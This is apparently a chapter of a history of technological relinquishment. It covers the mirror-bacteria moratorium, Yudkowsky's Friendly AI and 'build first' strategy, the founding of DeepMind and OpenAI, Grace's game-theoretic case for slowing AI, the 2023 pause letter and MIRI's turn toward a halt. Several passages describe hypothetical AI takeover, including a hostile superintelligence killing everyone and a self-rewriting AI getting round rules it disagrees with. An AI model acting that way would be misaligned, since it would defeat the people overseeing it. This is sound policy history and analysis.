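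In December 2024, 38 scientists asked in *Science* that nobody create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the article. They reasoned that immune systems, which recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, might fail to notice mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. The scientists thought the technology was at least a decade away. Some of them had worked towards mirror life, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project.

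Mirror bacteria closely resemble Drexler's omnivorous artificial "bacteria", and the proposed safeguards are similar too. The scientists considered containment and concluded that engineered weaknesses could fail or be removed. They recommended that funders refuse to support work aimed at mirror bacteria, but that research on mirror-image molecules continue. The people best placed to make mirror bacteria proposed this fine-grained relinquishment before anyone could make them.

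Nobody yet knows whether the restraint on mirror cells will hold. No laboratory had announced one by 2026, but none was yet able to build one. People already disagree about which research should be off limits, since some steps towards a mirror cell, such as a working mirror ribosome, would also make mirror-image drugs much cheaper to produce. This is again Joy's problem of "small, individually sensible advances", and it will become harder to solve as the drugs become more valuable.

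### What the cases have in common

| What people gave up, or asked others to | Who | How anyone checked | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | United States, 1969 | No foreign inspection | Held, as far as is known |
| Biological weapons | Soviet Union, by treaty in 1972 | Intelligence only | Broken from the start, in secret |
| Commercial nanomaterials | ETC Group asked governments, 2002–2003 | Never began | Refused; product rules came later |
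| Molecular manufacturing research | ETC Group asked governments, 2003 | Never began | Refused; no assembler exists |
| The published 1918 flu genome | Joy and Kurzweil asked scientists, 2005 | Never began | Refused; still public |
| Experiments that make viruses more dangerous | Flu researchers, 2012; US government, 2014 and 2025 | Control of federal money | Held while in force; both early pauses ended |
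| Cloning people | Many governments, from 1997 | National laws; a birth would be evidence | Held, as far as is known |
| Pregnancies from edited embryos | Many governments and scientists | National laws; a birth would be evidence | Broken in 2018; no other birth announced |
| Mirror bacteria | Scientists in the field, 2024 | Funders and publications | Too early to tell |

The relinquishments that lasted involved technologies in weak demand. American generals could do without biological weapons, and almost no parents want a clone. The generals had nuclear weapons instead and the parents had ordinary fertility treatment, so they lost little. The Soviet leaders evidently saw more value in biological weapons than Nixon did, although historians still don't know what they meant to use them for. Because demand can differ between countries, one may keep a technology that another can easily give up.

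It also helps if few people can do the work. Thirty-nine flu researchers could agree to a pause by letter, but nanomaterials had too many makers for that. The 1918 flu genome is an extreme case, because any number of people could have a copy once it was on the internet. This suggests restraint works best before knowledge spreads, which supports Joy's sense of urgency and the timing of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria.

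How visible the work is matters less than one might expect for the decision to give it up, but it matters a great deal for whether others can rely on that decision. A cloned or edited child has a genome that anyone can test, and He Jiankui wanted recognition, so he revealed his own work. A hidden weapons laboratory leaves no such evidence, and the people in it have good reason to keep quiet. Federal funding is visible to the government that provides it but not to other countries' regulators.

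No relinquishment on the list lasted where demand was strong, many developers were capable and the work was easy to hide. This does not prove that such a relinquishment is impossible, because the list has only eight or nine cases and governments have seldom seriously tried one. The general claim that relinquishment is impossible was wrong, but those who made it may be right about the cases they cared most about.

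The list also has a bias that more research cannot entirely remove, because a broken promise gets into the record only if somebody finds out. Anyone who had drawn up this table in 1978 would have put the 1972 treaty among the successes, because the Soviet scientists who knew it was being broken were not free to say so. The same could be true today of any row marked "as far as is known". The list misses some successes too, since engineers and officials who quietly decide against a dangerous project rarely publish the decision. The two errors don't cancel out, because Joy was writing about technologies for which a single hidden breach might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

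## Why singularitarians chose to build safe AI first, 2001 to 2014

Some of the people who most feared that one hidden project could destroy the world wanted to build a safe superintelligent machine before anyone built a dangerous one, rather than ask for a ban. They expected somebody to build a machine more intelligent than people even if it was illegal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young self-taught researcher who had helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, made this case more fully than anyone else. He at first advocated bringing about the singularity faster, according to *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025).

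In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky described a safe machine, which he called a Friendly AI, as one that does what people ask as long as this hurts nobody else, and that never causes involuntary pain or death. He rejected the usual idea of imposing unbreakable rules on a machine, arguing that a mind able to rewrite itself would get round any rule it disagreed with. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. Safety therefore depended on the designers giving the machine good motives at the start.

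### Regulation, relinquishment and selective support

*Creating Friendly AI* closes with a chapter on policy, in which Yudkowsky marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus. He begins by comparing risks, arguing that people who find every risk of extinction equally intolerable may prefer a plan that has a 5 percent chance of avoiding the danger entirely and a 95 percent chance of running into a 90 percent risk. That comes to about an 86 percent chance of extinction, far worse than accepting a 20 percent risk. In *Keeping AI at bay*, posted to a mailing list that spring, he accused Joy of this mistake and said that anyone who wanted to slow down should explain in detail why doing so would reduce the risk.

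The rule is sound, but either side can use it. Yudkowsky made up the numbers to illustrate it, and someone who thinks building AI carries the 86 percent risk can use the same rule to argue for a ban.

He thought delay was riskier because faster computers would let less able people build an AI, while the skill needed to make it safe would stay the same. Nobody knew how much computing power an AI would need, and he thought it depended on how clever its builders were. He pictured the intelligence a team needs to create AI as a line, high above human levels in 2001 but sinking as computers improve. The peaks below the line are the best AI projects, and AI arrives when the line touches the tallest peak. Making the AI Friendly takes understanding, which faster computers don't provide. If the world waited long enough, any good hacker could build an AI, and after that it might happen by accident.

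This was Yudkowsky's best argument against delay, and it was new, since More and Kurzweil had mostly argued that a ban would fail or do too much harm. It holds only if computers keep improving during the delay, as he thought they would. He wanted to see people get rid of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, before he would believe they could turn the whole planet away from computing.

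Yudkowsky objected to regulation because officials could not check whether an AI was Friendly. An inspector could verify that a nanomachine's blueprint was encrypted, as the Foresight guidelines required, but he compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring programmers to write well-organised code, which would only teach bad programmers to write code that looked well organised. He also expected Congress to settle on the kind of absolute rules he had already rejected. He preferred informal pressure from people who understood the problem, and trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle it well.

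That objection does not apply to a ban. An inspector enforcing a ban would only have to recognise work on AI, not tell whether an AI was Friendly. Yudkowsky instead argued against relinquishment on the grounds that Joy kept writing "we", as if humanity could act together. If humanity were united enough to give up AI, he argued, it could more easily end world hunger. He thought that, at most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Better computers would still bring AI within reach of the countries that refused, then of small factions, and then of a lone hacker.

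He also explained why AI was harder to give up than cloning. Opponents of cloning succeed if it stays rare, expensive and disreputable, but he called AI a catalytic technology, meaning that its opponents would have to prevent anyone from developing it even once. He argued that relinquishment made sense only if delaying AI by a few years was worth letting a noncompliant state or faction develop it first. A ban would drive the work underground, as Kurzweil had also warned, and would stop researchers from publishing on Friendliness. He thought advocates of a ban would not notice this last harm, because they never planned for AI being developed anyway.

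With selective support, people choose the technology they want to come first and help develop it. Every extra supporter does some good, whereas a campaign for a law achieves little until it has enough power to pass one. Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology because a Friendly AI could help people manage nanotechnology, and he could not see how nanotechnology would help anyone make AI Friendly.

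Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, publicly disagreed, and in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) he called the neglect of politics a fundamental error. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the chances of a good outcome, which he said no supporter of regulation had yet managed to do. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard replied that his case rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation. This doesn't meet the challenge, but Yudkowsky could not have met a similar one, because he had a theory of Friendliness but nobody had a design that a team could build and test.

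### Strategies that need everyone, most people or a few

By 2008 Yudkowsky had a more general way of ranking plans. He set it out in a chapter with the title *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, which appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom edited with Milan Cirkovic. Yudkowsky sorted plans by how many people have to cooperate:

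- Unanimous strategies fail if one person or small group defects. He called them unworkable, though people keep proposing them.
- Majoritarian strategies need most of some large group, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. They sometimes work, but they take decades, and history books mostly leave out the movements that came to nothing.
- Local strategies need enough will, talent and money in one place. Raising $100 million is hard, but much easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

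Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a small group can speed up a good technology, but slowing down a bad one requires most people to cooperate. Halting a technology, he wrote, "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy".

Whether a local strategy could work for AI depended on what he called the first-mover effect. He thought the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence would probably settle the future for everyone. If it were hostile, it could kill everybody, and if it were Friendly, it could stop hostile AIs from appearing. He compared the threshold to the one crossed by the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The physicists had added material slowly and steadily. Once each fission caused on average 1.0006 others, the reaction grew by itself and doubled every two minutes, while at 0.9994 it would have died away. An AI that can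 improve its own design might behave in the same way, depending on whether each improvement led on average to slightly more or slightly less than one other. Decades of slow research would then be a poor guide to how fast the AI would improve.

If Yudkowsky was right, one team could save everyone. It would have to succeed on the first attempt, before any other team built an AI to a lower standard, and he called this an extremely difficult technical challenge. His chapter also describes a world in which one AI can destroy humanity and no AI can stop people from building more. He wrote that humanity would be doomed in that world because someone would eventually build the AI that destroys it, just as anyone who keeps dealing cards from a deck eventually deals the ace of clubs.

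The weak point in this ranking is the assumption that almost anyone could defect. A halt needs everyone's agreement only if everyone could do the work, and not everyone could do the flu experiments. Yudkowsky thought that AI required missing knowledge more than large installations, and that its raw material was already in every wristwatch and dishwasher. He accepted that regulation might control a few very expensive supercomputers, but doubted that this would help. He would not have opposed it, because he did not expect the careful teams to need such machines.

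In the 2020s, companies trained the most capable AI systems in enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. A halt therefore needs the agreement of the governments that control the chips and the sites, which makes it majoritarian by Yudkowsky's definition. It might still be temporary, since "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop", as he put it. He has since changed his mind about the main point, and he and Nate Soares discuss how governments could police AI chips in "Can a technology really be stopped?", part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

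### Bostrom's conjecture and the order of inventions

Bostrom (2009) gave the most careful version of the view that technology can't be stopped. His "Technological Completion Conjecture", in *The Future of Humanity*, is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, provided that scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease". On this view, research priorities affect when people get a capability, but even a neglected one will eventually arrive, because general progress in instruments and understanding makes it so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

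The conjecture is narrower than it sounds. It sets no dates, so a ban could last two hundred years without contradicting it. It concerns capabilities and, as Bostrom pointed out, does not predict that anyone will use them. The United States had a working biological arsenal and destroyed it, which is consistent with the conjecture.

Bostrom also named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop however long people worked on it, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though science in general continued. A permanent relinquishment would be an example of the second. So nobody can use the conjecture to prove that permanent relinquishment is impossible, because the conjecture is true only if no such relinquishment ever happens. Evidence will not settle the question either, because although nobody is known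 to have cloned a person, for example, a defender can always answer that somebody will do so later.

Even if every capability eventually arrives, people can still influence the order, and Bostrom thought the outcome might depend on it. In 2002 he had given the name differential technological development to the strategy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. This resembles the "targeted delay" that Drexler had recommended in 1986. The advice became standard among people worried about AI. The strategy series *AI Risk and Opportunity* listed it alongside forming a Friendly AI team and finding ways to confine an AI.

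Yudkowsky's chapter gives a good reason to take slowing dangerous technologies seriously. Like Drexler, he thought attack was usually easier than defence. He pointed out that guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, that armies used smallpox before anyone had a vaccine, and that no shield can yet stop a nuclear explosion. If protection is harder, extra money for it may not be enough. He also thought people overlook how dangers add up. Even if a benevolent group of governments developed nanotechnology and prevented every accident and attack, the resulting tiny, powerful computers could allow somebody to produce a hostile AI by brute force.

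Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that the best way to influence how fast technologies develop was almost always to accelerate the one you like. The singularitarians mostly followed this advice and tried to speed up Friendly AI rather than slow other kinds of AI. This was sensible for a tiny institute, which could pay a few researchers but could not slow an industry. But Friendly AI would itself be a kind of AI, so work that brought it closer might bring the other kinds closer too.

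One singularitarian, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, did propose an enforced delay. He believed that nobody yet knew how to create Friendly AI. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, he suggested that people might build an "AI Nanny", slightly more intelligent than humans and able to watch everyone, to hold back other AIs until somebody had solved the safety problem. Yudkowsky's answer to plans of this type, in his chapter, is that an AI with a limit on its abilities is useless unless it can prevent people from building one without the limit. A nanny strong enough to do that would already have to be trustworthy, but the reason for wanting a nanny was that nobody knew how to make a trustworthy AI.

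### Whether safety research could finish first

Building safe AI first is a good plan only if making an AI Friendly is the smaller part of the work. In 2001 Yudkowsky predicted that even a very rushed project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. A careful team would therefore lose little time to a careless one, and differences in money or talent would matter more. He called this a prediction of his theory, and he had no data because nobody had built either part.

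He said the estimate held only while computing power was sufficient for AI but not hugely abundant, a condition that turned out to be important. With enough computing power, methods such as directed evolution, in which a computer tries many variations and keeps what works, do as well as deliberate design or better. Friendliness is harder to achieve by those methods, and he thought it could then become the largest part of the job.

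Six years later, the head start he had hoped for did not exist. When he searched the technical literature on AI, he found mostly short, non-technical papers that had no major reference in common except Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. He noted one exception, a widely used textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which called for research on the risks. He complained that users of neural networks have no idea how the networks reach decisions. He wrote that the nightmare would be a set of mature, powerful and public techniques that could produce an AI, but could not produce a Friendly one unless researchers repeated decades of work from scratch.

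Yudkowsky's 2008 warning was close to what happened, and much more accurate than his 2001 estimate. Companies built the leading systems of the 2020s from neural networks, using huge amounts of computing power, and their own engineers only partly understand how the networks work. The warning seems to imply that if ordinary AI research was heading for the nightmare, slowing it was worth a good deal, even by an imperfect majoritarian strategy, but Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion.

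Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised a different problem in an online discussion with Yudkowsky in the late 2000s. He described the plan as working out an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AI, and called it risky in practice. A team that waits for the full solution is unlikely to finish first unless everyone else waits too, so a local strategy depends on other people's behaviour more than Yudkowsky's classification suggests.

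### How the warnings helped to start companies

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with the broad abilities of a person.) Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai", according to Smoking Robot (2023).

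Altman was needling Yudkowsky, who had spent months blaming people like Altman for the coming end of the world, so his ranking of Yudkowsky above everyone else deserves little weight. But other accounts support the details. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. Hagey identifies the funder as the investor Peter Thiel, and writes that Yudkowsky had influenced Thiel's early AI investments and inspired one of DeepMind's founders. She traces part of OpenAI's origin to the same circle, including conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress.

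Private messages provide better evidence. On 25 May 2015, a little over a year after Google bought DeepMind, Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, according to court records reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI under Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, with a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world. Altman, Musk and several others launched OpenAI that December.

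The first half of this reasoning is the same as Yudkowsky's. The email doesn't show where Altman got it, and More and Drexler had made similar arguments. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives* recalls that Altman and Musk had both read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book, and met him in 2015, which makes some influence likely.

Yudkowsky wanted a particular team to be first because it would know how to make the AI Friendly, and he saw no advantage in being first without that knowledge. Altman's message to Musk was instead about who would own the technology. Once the founders had accepted that AI was inevitable, they could start a company without knowing how to make AI Friendly, even though that knowledge was supposed to justify starting one.

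It is much harder to say how far the warnings sped up AI. In a discussion of *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, one commenter thought that OpenAI had sped it up, but asked whether there was any other example on that scale. Another replied that market forces would produce AGI sooner or later if it was possible. By 2012, neural networks had started winning image recognition competitions and large companies were already hiring people who could train them, so DeepMind and OpenAI probably changed when AI advanced and which companies led more than the direction it took. But the timing matters a great deal to anyone who wanted safety research to have a head start.

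### What one more laboratory adds

Yudkowsky knew in 2001 that rival AI projects were dangerous. He recommended that a team raise its AI's abilities gradually, under supervision, but quickly enough to stay ahead of less careful projects. A smaller lead would leave less time for supervision. He also thought that if computing power became extremely abundant, a project that skipped the work on Friendliness would finish first. In that case, he wrote, humanity might survive ten competing leading projects "but not a hundred".

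The risk grows with the number of leading projects. Suppose each has an independent 5 percent chance of cutting corners, and a project that does so wins. With ten projects, the chance that at least one cuts corners is about 40 percent, and with a hundred it is over 99 percent. Under these assumptions, a new laboratory as careful as the others still makes the outcome worse. It helps only if it is careful enough to influence or overtake the rest.

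The founders who took these dangers seriously soon saw one another as dangerous. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Two of his OpenAI colleagues wrote that he feared Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, could use AGI to create a dictatorship. Musk left OpenAI in 2018. According to Fortune (2023), he started xAI in 2023 because he thought he should take an active part in the technology to keep it from endangering people, and he said the company was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI.

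In June 2015, OpenAI's founders were also preparing a letter on regulation. Altman proposed releasing it only once the laboratory was under way, because he expected that more people would then support it. Musk answered "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. Yudkowsky had put building ahead of regulation because he thought regulation would do harm, whereas Altman apparently thought the world needed some constraints on AI but still wanted the laboratory to come first.

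## From building first to calling for a halt, 2020 to 2024

Yudkowsky thought building first made sense only if somebody could work out how to make a powerful AI safe before anyone built one. His institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, began its most ambitious attempt to do this in 2017, mostly in secret. Engineers train modern neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers little by little to improve the network's answers. The resulting networks are hard to understand, so MIRI's researchers wanted to base AI on a different method that would let people follow its reasoning.

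In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that this project had "largely failed". He did not know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. They had also moved too slowly for a field that he thought was working under a deadline. Money was probably not the trouble, since the institute expected to spend more than $7.4 million that year. Outsiders can't tell which of his explanations is right, because most of the work was never public. MIRI made a further push in 2020 and 2021. In *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee calls it the right bet but says it led to essentially nothing.

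The institute looked for another technical plan that might still make the first human-level AI safe. Soares did not conclude that people should stop building AI, and the institute made a halt its main aim only three years later, after public opinion had changed.

### Faster models and a forecast of failure

During those years companies improved language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text, much faster than most people had expected. OpenAI's GPT-3 could write passable paragraphs in 2020. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, reportedly gained 100 million users within two months, as MIRI recalled in a newsletter. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10 percent, though a later analysis put GPT-4 lower.

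Soares already expected human-level AI within his lifetime. In 2021 he put the odds of reaching it by 2070 at about 85 percent, according to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, partly because he thought AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "Death With Dignity". The title was a joke, but he really did no longer expect anyone to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make a powerful AI pursue what people want. He proposed that people measure their efforts by how much they raised the logarithm of the odds of survival, meaning the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. Each doubling of the odds counts as one unit, so going from one chance in a million to two is worth as much as going from one in three to one in two. This keeps people working when the chances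 look tiny, but it is a poor guide for anyone who can choose between the two improvements, since the second would save far more lives on average.

He still thought a halt would fail. If DeepMind and Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees had started in 2021, both held back, he wrote, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that he posted that June, he argued that the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train AI were everywhere, and that five other laboratories would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could. He thought that if the leaders all refrained, they would only postpone the deadline unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. So by mid-2022 he had given up on building a safe AI first and saw no alternative plan.

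### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, thought her colleagues were judging plans to build safe AI and plans to slow AI down by different standards. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay published on 22 December, she imagined people who spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, give up, and then reject preventing dangerous machines because that would mean coordinating many people. She used "slowing down" to mean anything from reduced funding to a halt on particular kinds of work until somebody could show that they were safe.

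Her colleagues had given her many reasons to dismiss the idea. They said a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and its most careful companies, and that no one could coordinate the whole world. They also said that AI researchers would come to see safety researchers as enemies, that regulators would not understand the technology, and that a delay would only mean dying a few years later.

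Grace began her answer by arguing that people often hold back valuable technologies, and she listed nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. Many delays happen without any opponent. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 what mould does to bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. The list is good evidence that profitable technologies can be stopped, but weaker evidence that restraint is wise. Max More could have used one of her examples against her, since by her account the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year around the world.

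She also thought people pictured coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. People everywhere avoid eating sand without a treaty, because nearly everyone knows it is a bad idea. If a dangerous AI would kill its owner too, spreading accurate information might do much to deter people from building it. But this works only when people agree about the danger, and the heads of AI companies either did not believe in it or thought they could manage it.

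Her answer about arms races is the most original part of the essay. She started with a simple game in which two players each own ten units of wealth and can pay one unit to build weapons. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In this game it always pays to build. Grace then supposed that if anybody builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose everything. The average result for one player is then:

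| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **You build** | −1 | −6 |

The −1 is the expected result of giving up one unit for an even chance of gaining or losing ten. Each player's best move is now to copy the other, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to change.

The result depends heavily on the 50 percent chance of destruction. With her other numbers unchanged, building against a player who holds back is the better choice if that chance is below 45 percent. Grace pointed out that extinction is far worse than she had assumed. If it counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the threshold falls to about 8 percent, which is within the 5 to 10 percent chance of destroying humanity that, she said, the median machine-learning researcher gave in surveys. But against a player who is already building, building is the better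 choice until the chance reaches 90 percent, whichever loss is used. Her model therefore gives people a much stronger reason not to start a race than to leave one.

The 90 percent figure is based on the assumption that a second builder adds no danger, which is doubtful, since each new laboratory might cut corners. Suppose that extinction is a loss of 100 units and that one builder creates a 50 percent risk. The second player should then hold back if joining would raise the risk above 54 percent. In a more detailed model, Grace found a case in which a player should put everything into safety even though the rival was racing and the chance of doom was only 7 percent. The player gave up an even chance of building the AI first, but half the benefit of the safety work reached the rival, which in her model was worth more than the lost chance of winning.

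She argued that regulators do not have to understand something if they only want to slow it down. Yudkowsky's 2001 objection that officials could not check whether an AI was Friendly therefore does not count against a slowdown.

Grace thought her colleagues tended to treat any nonzero force as unlimited, so a halt that could not last forever seemed to them to last no time at all. She pointed out that a one-year delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and that public opinion can change in much less time, as it did in February 2020. She was not sure that any particular attempt to slow AI was a good idea and asked only that people think about it, a modest conclusion that she supported well.

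### The letter of March 2023

Three months later, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) got many more people thinking about it. This open letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. It is dated 22 March and reached the press about a week later. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly.

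The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm, but they did not ask for a halt to AI in general. Some of their reasons would have been familiar to Joy, such as the fear that machines might outnumber and replace us. They also worried about propaganda and the loss of jobs, and they objected to who was deciding: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

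The precedents they listed were human cloning, changes to human genes that children would inherit, gain-of-function research and eugenics. The ban on cloning has held, as far as anyone knows, but He Jiankui had already broken the rules on editing embryos, and both early pauses on flu research had ended. No companies were competing to sell any of the four to millions of customers.

Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures early on, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total has since reached 31,810. The signatures of Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell mattered more to AI researchers. Bengio is a pioneer of neural networks and founded the Quebec AI institute Mila. Russell co-wrote the textbook that Yudkowsky had praised in 2008 for taking the risks seriously. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

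No leading company paused. Sam Altman said in April that the signatories had missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but OpenAI had set that schedule itself. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model, and in December it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk had incorporated xAI in the same month as the letter.

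Governments did not impose a moratorium either. In October President Biden ordered companies to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations, and in November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety. The letter probably helped make these steps possible, though ChatGPT played a larger part. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic ignored the letter's request to stop, though they agreed with its signatories about the danger. In May, within ten weeks of the letter, they had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

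### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *TIME* on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like the current circumstances was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". People had been working on AI for more than 60 years, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. Engineers usually learn from failures, but he thought nobody would survive a failure with superhuman AI. He saw no plan that a six-month pause would help to complete.

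He asked for these measures:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies;
- the closure of all the large clusters of GPUs;
- a legal ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, which would come down over the years as programmers found more efficient methods;
- the tracking of every GPU sold;
- immediate agreements between countries, so that the work could not simply move abroad.

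If he could write any law he liked, he might exempt AI that worked only on biology, but he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated matters.

These proposals reverse his 2008 position that halting a technology was an impossible strategy because everyone would have to cooperate. They partly answer that objection, since the most advanced training by then required data centres that governments could find. Lowering the limit on computing power over time also addresses his old worry that ordinary computers would catch up, but only temporarily. Eventually the limit would cover computers owned by universities, small firms and individuals, and inspectors would face the problem Drexler described in 1986.

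To enforce the moratorium, Yudkowsky wanted countries to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even one in a country that had not joined the agreement. He also wanted diplomats to say that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers would accept some risk of one to stop large training runs. A reporter soon raised his prediction at a White House press briefing. Readers of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, argued online over whether he was advocating violence. One pointed out that he wanted governments to adopt a policy on strikes, not carry out any particular strike. Another thought the proposal went considerably further than international treaties.

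The reader who defended him was right about what he wrote. An arms-control treaty with military enforcement is an old idea, and Baruch had demanded punishment that no great power could veto. But the case for force depends on how likely extinction is. The philosopher Émile Torres reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance at above 95 percent, which would make even a substantial risk of nuclear war worth taking. A government that put the chance at 1 percent could reasonably think the airstrike more dangerous than the data centre, and would see an attack on its own data centre as an act of war. For Yudkowsky's plan to work, most nuclear powers would first have to accept something close to his estimate. He seems to have understood this, since he wrote that such a large request would succeed only if policymakers realised that their own children would otherwise die.

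### MIRI makes a halt its main aim

On 4 January 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that it had changed its strategy in 2023. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment in time to prevent extinction. He had some hope, though, because many more people, including policymakers, had been discussing the danger since ChatGPT, and discussing it better. The institute now put policy first, then public communication, then research. Its policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than humans until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless users.

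MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving the alignment problem in time and, "relatively speaking", more hopeful about agreements between governments to "hit the brakes" for a very long time. MIRI was comparing two unlikely plans, as Grace had wanted people to do. Yudkowsky had made the same kind of comparison in 2001, before either plan had been tried at any scale, and had chosen to build.

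The change did not make the institute bioconservative. According to a footnote quoted by a reader in a comment on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and Yudkowsky thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They thought people should first enhance their own minds, for instance by uploading them to computers, and let the resulting smarter people solve the problem. The reader asked whether it would be better to work on uploading straight away. Another answered that uploading seemed many decades off and extremely dangerous AI perhaps only a few years. If those guesses are right, the enhancement plan depends on a halt that lasts for decades. It also shifts some of the danger from AI to enhanced people, because, as a third reader objected, an uploaded person with superhuman powers might destroy everyone by accident.

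A critic in the same discussion predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would succeed only in discouraging technical research. MIRI had little to lose by the change, since by its own account its main technical project had failed, and it continued to fund some research. The change would do more harm if it discouraged researchers elsewhere who were making progress.

### The replies of 2023

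Kurzweil explained in a short public statement why he had not signed the letter. He called the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" "too vague to be practical". He thought that companies or countries that agreed to a pause might fall far behind those that refused, and that AI offered tremendous benefits in medicine, education and renewable energy. He took the safety concerns seriously but thought people could address them in a more tailored way. He had told Joy the same in 2000, when he also preferred narrow restrictions to broad ones, and in 2023 he still did not name any work on AI that people should give up. He was right that the criterion was vague, since nobody had defined "powerful" and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing GPT-4 had taken. A limit on the number of calculations would largely fix this drafting fault.

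Max More also opposed the pause. In 2004 he had proposed a "proactionary principle", under which people who want to restrict a technology must count the benefits they would give up as well as the risks. In 2023 he applied it to AI, arguing that people should weigh the chance to defeat ageing and disease alongside the chance of extinction. He had made the same argument, about "serial extinction", in his reply to Joy, and it is still fair to ask his opponents to weigh both the benefits and the risks.

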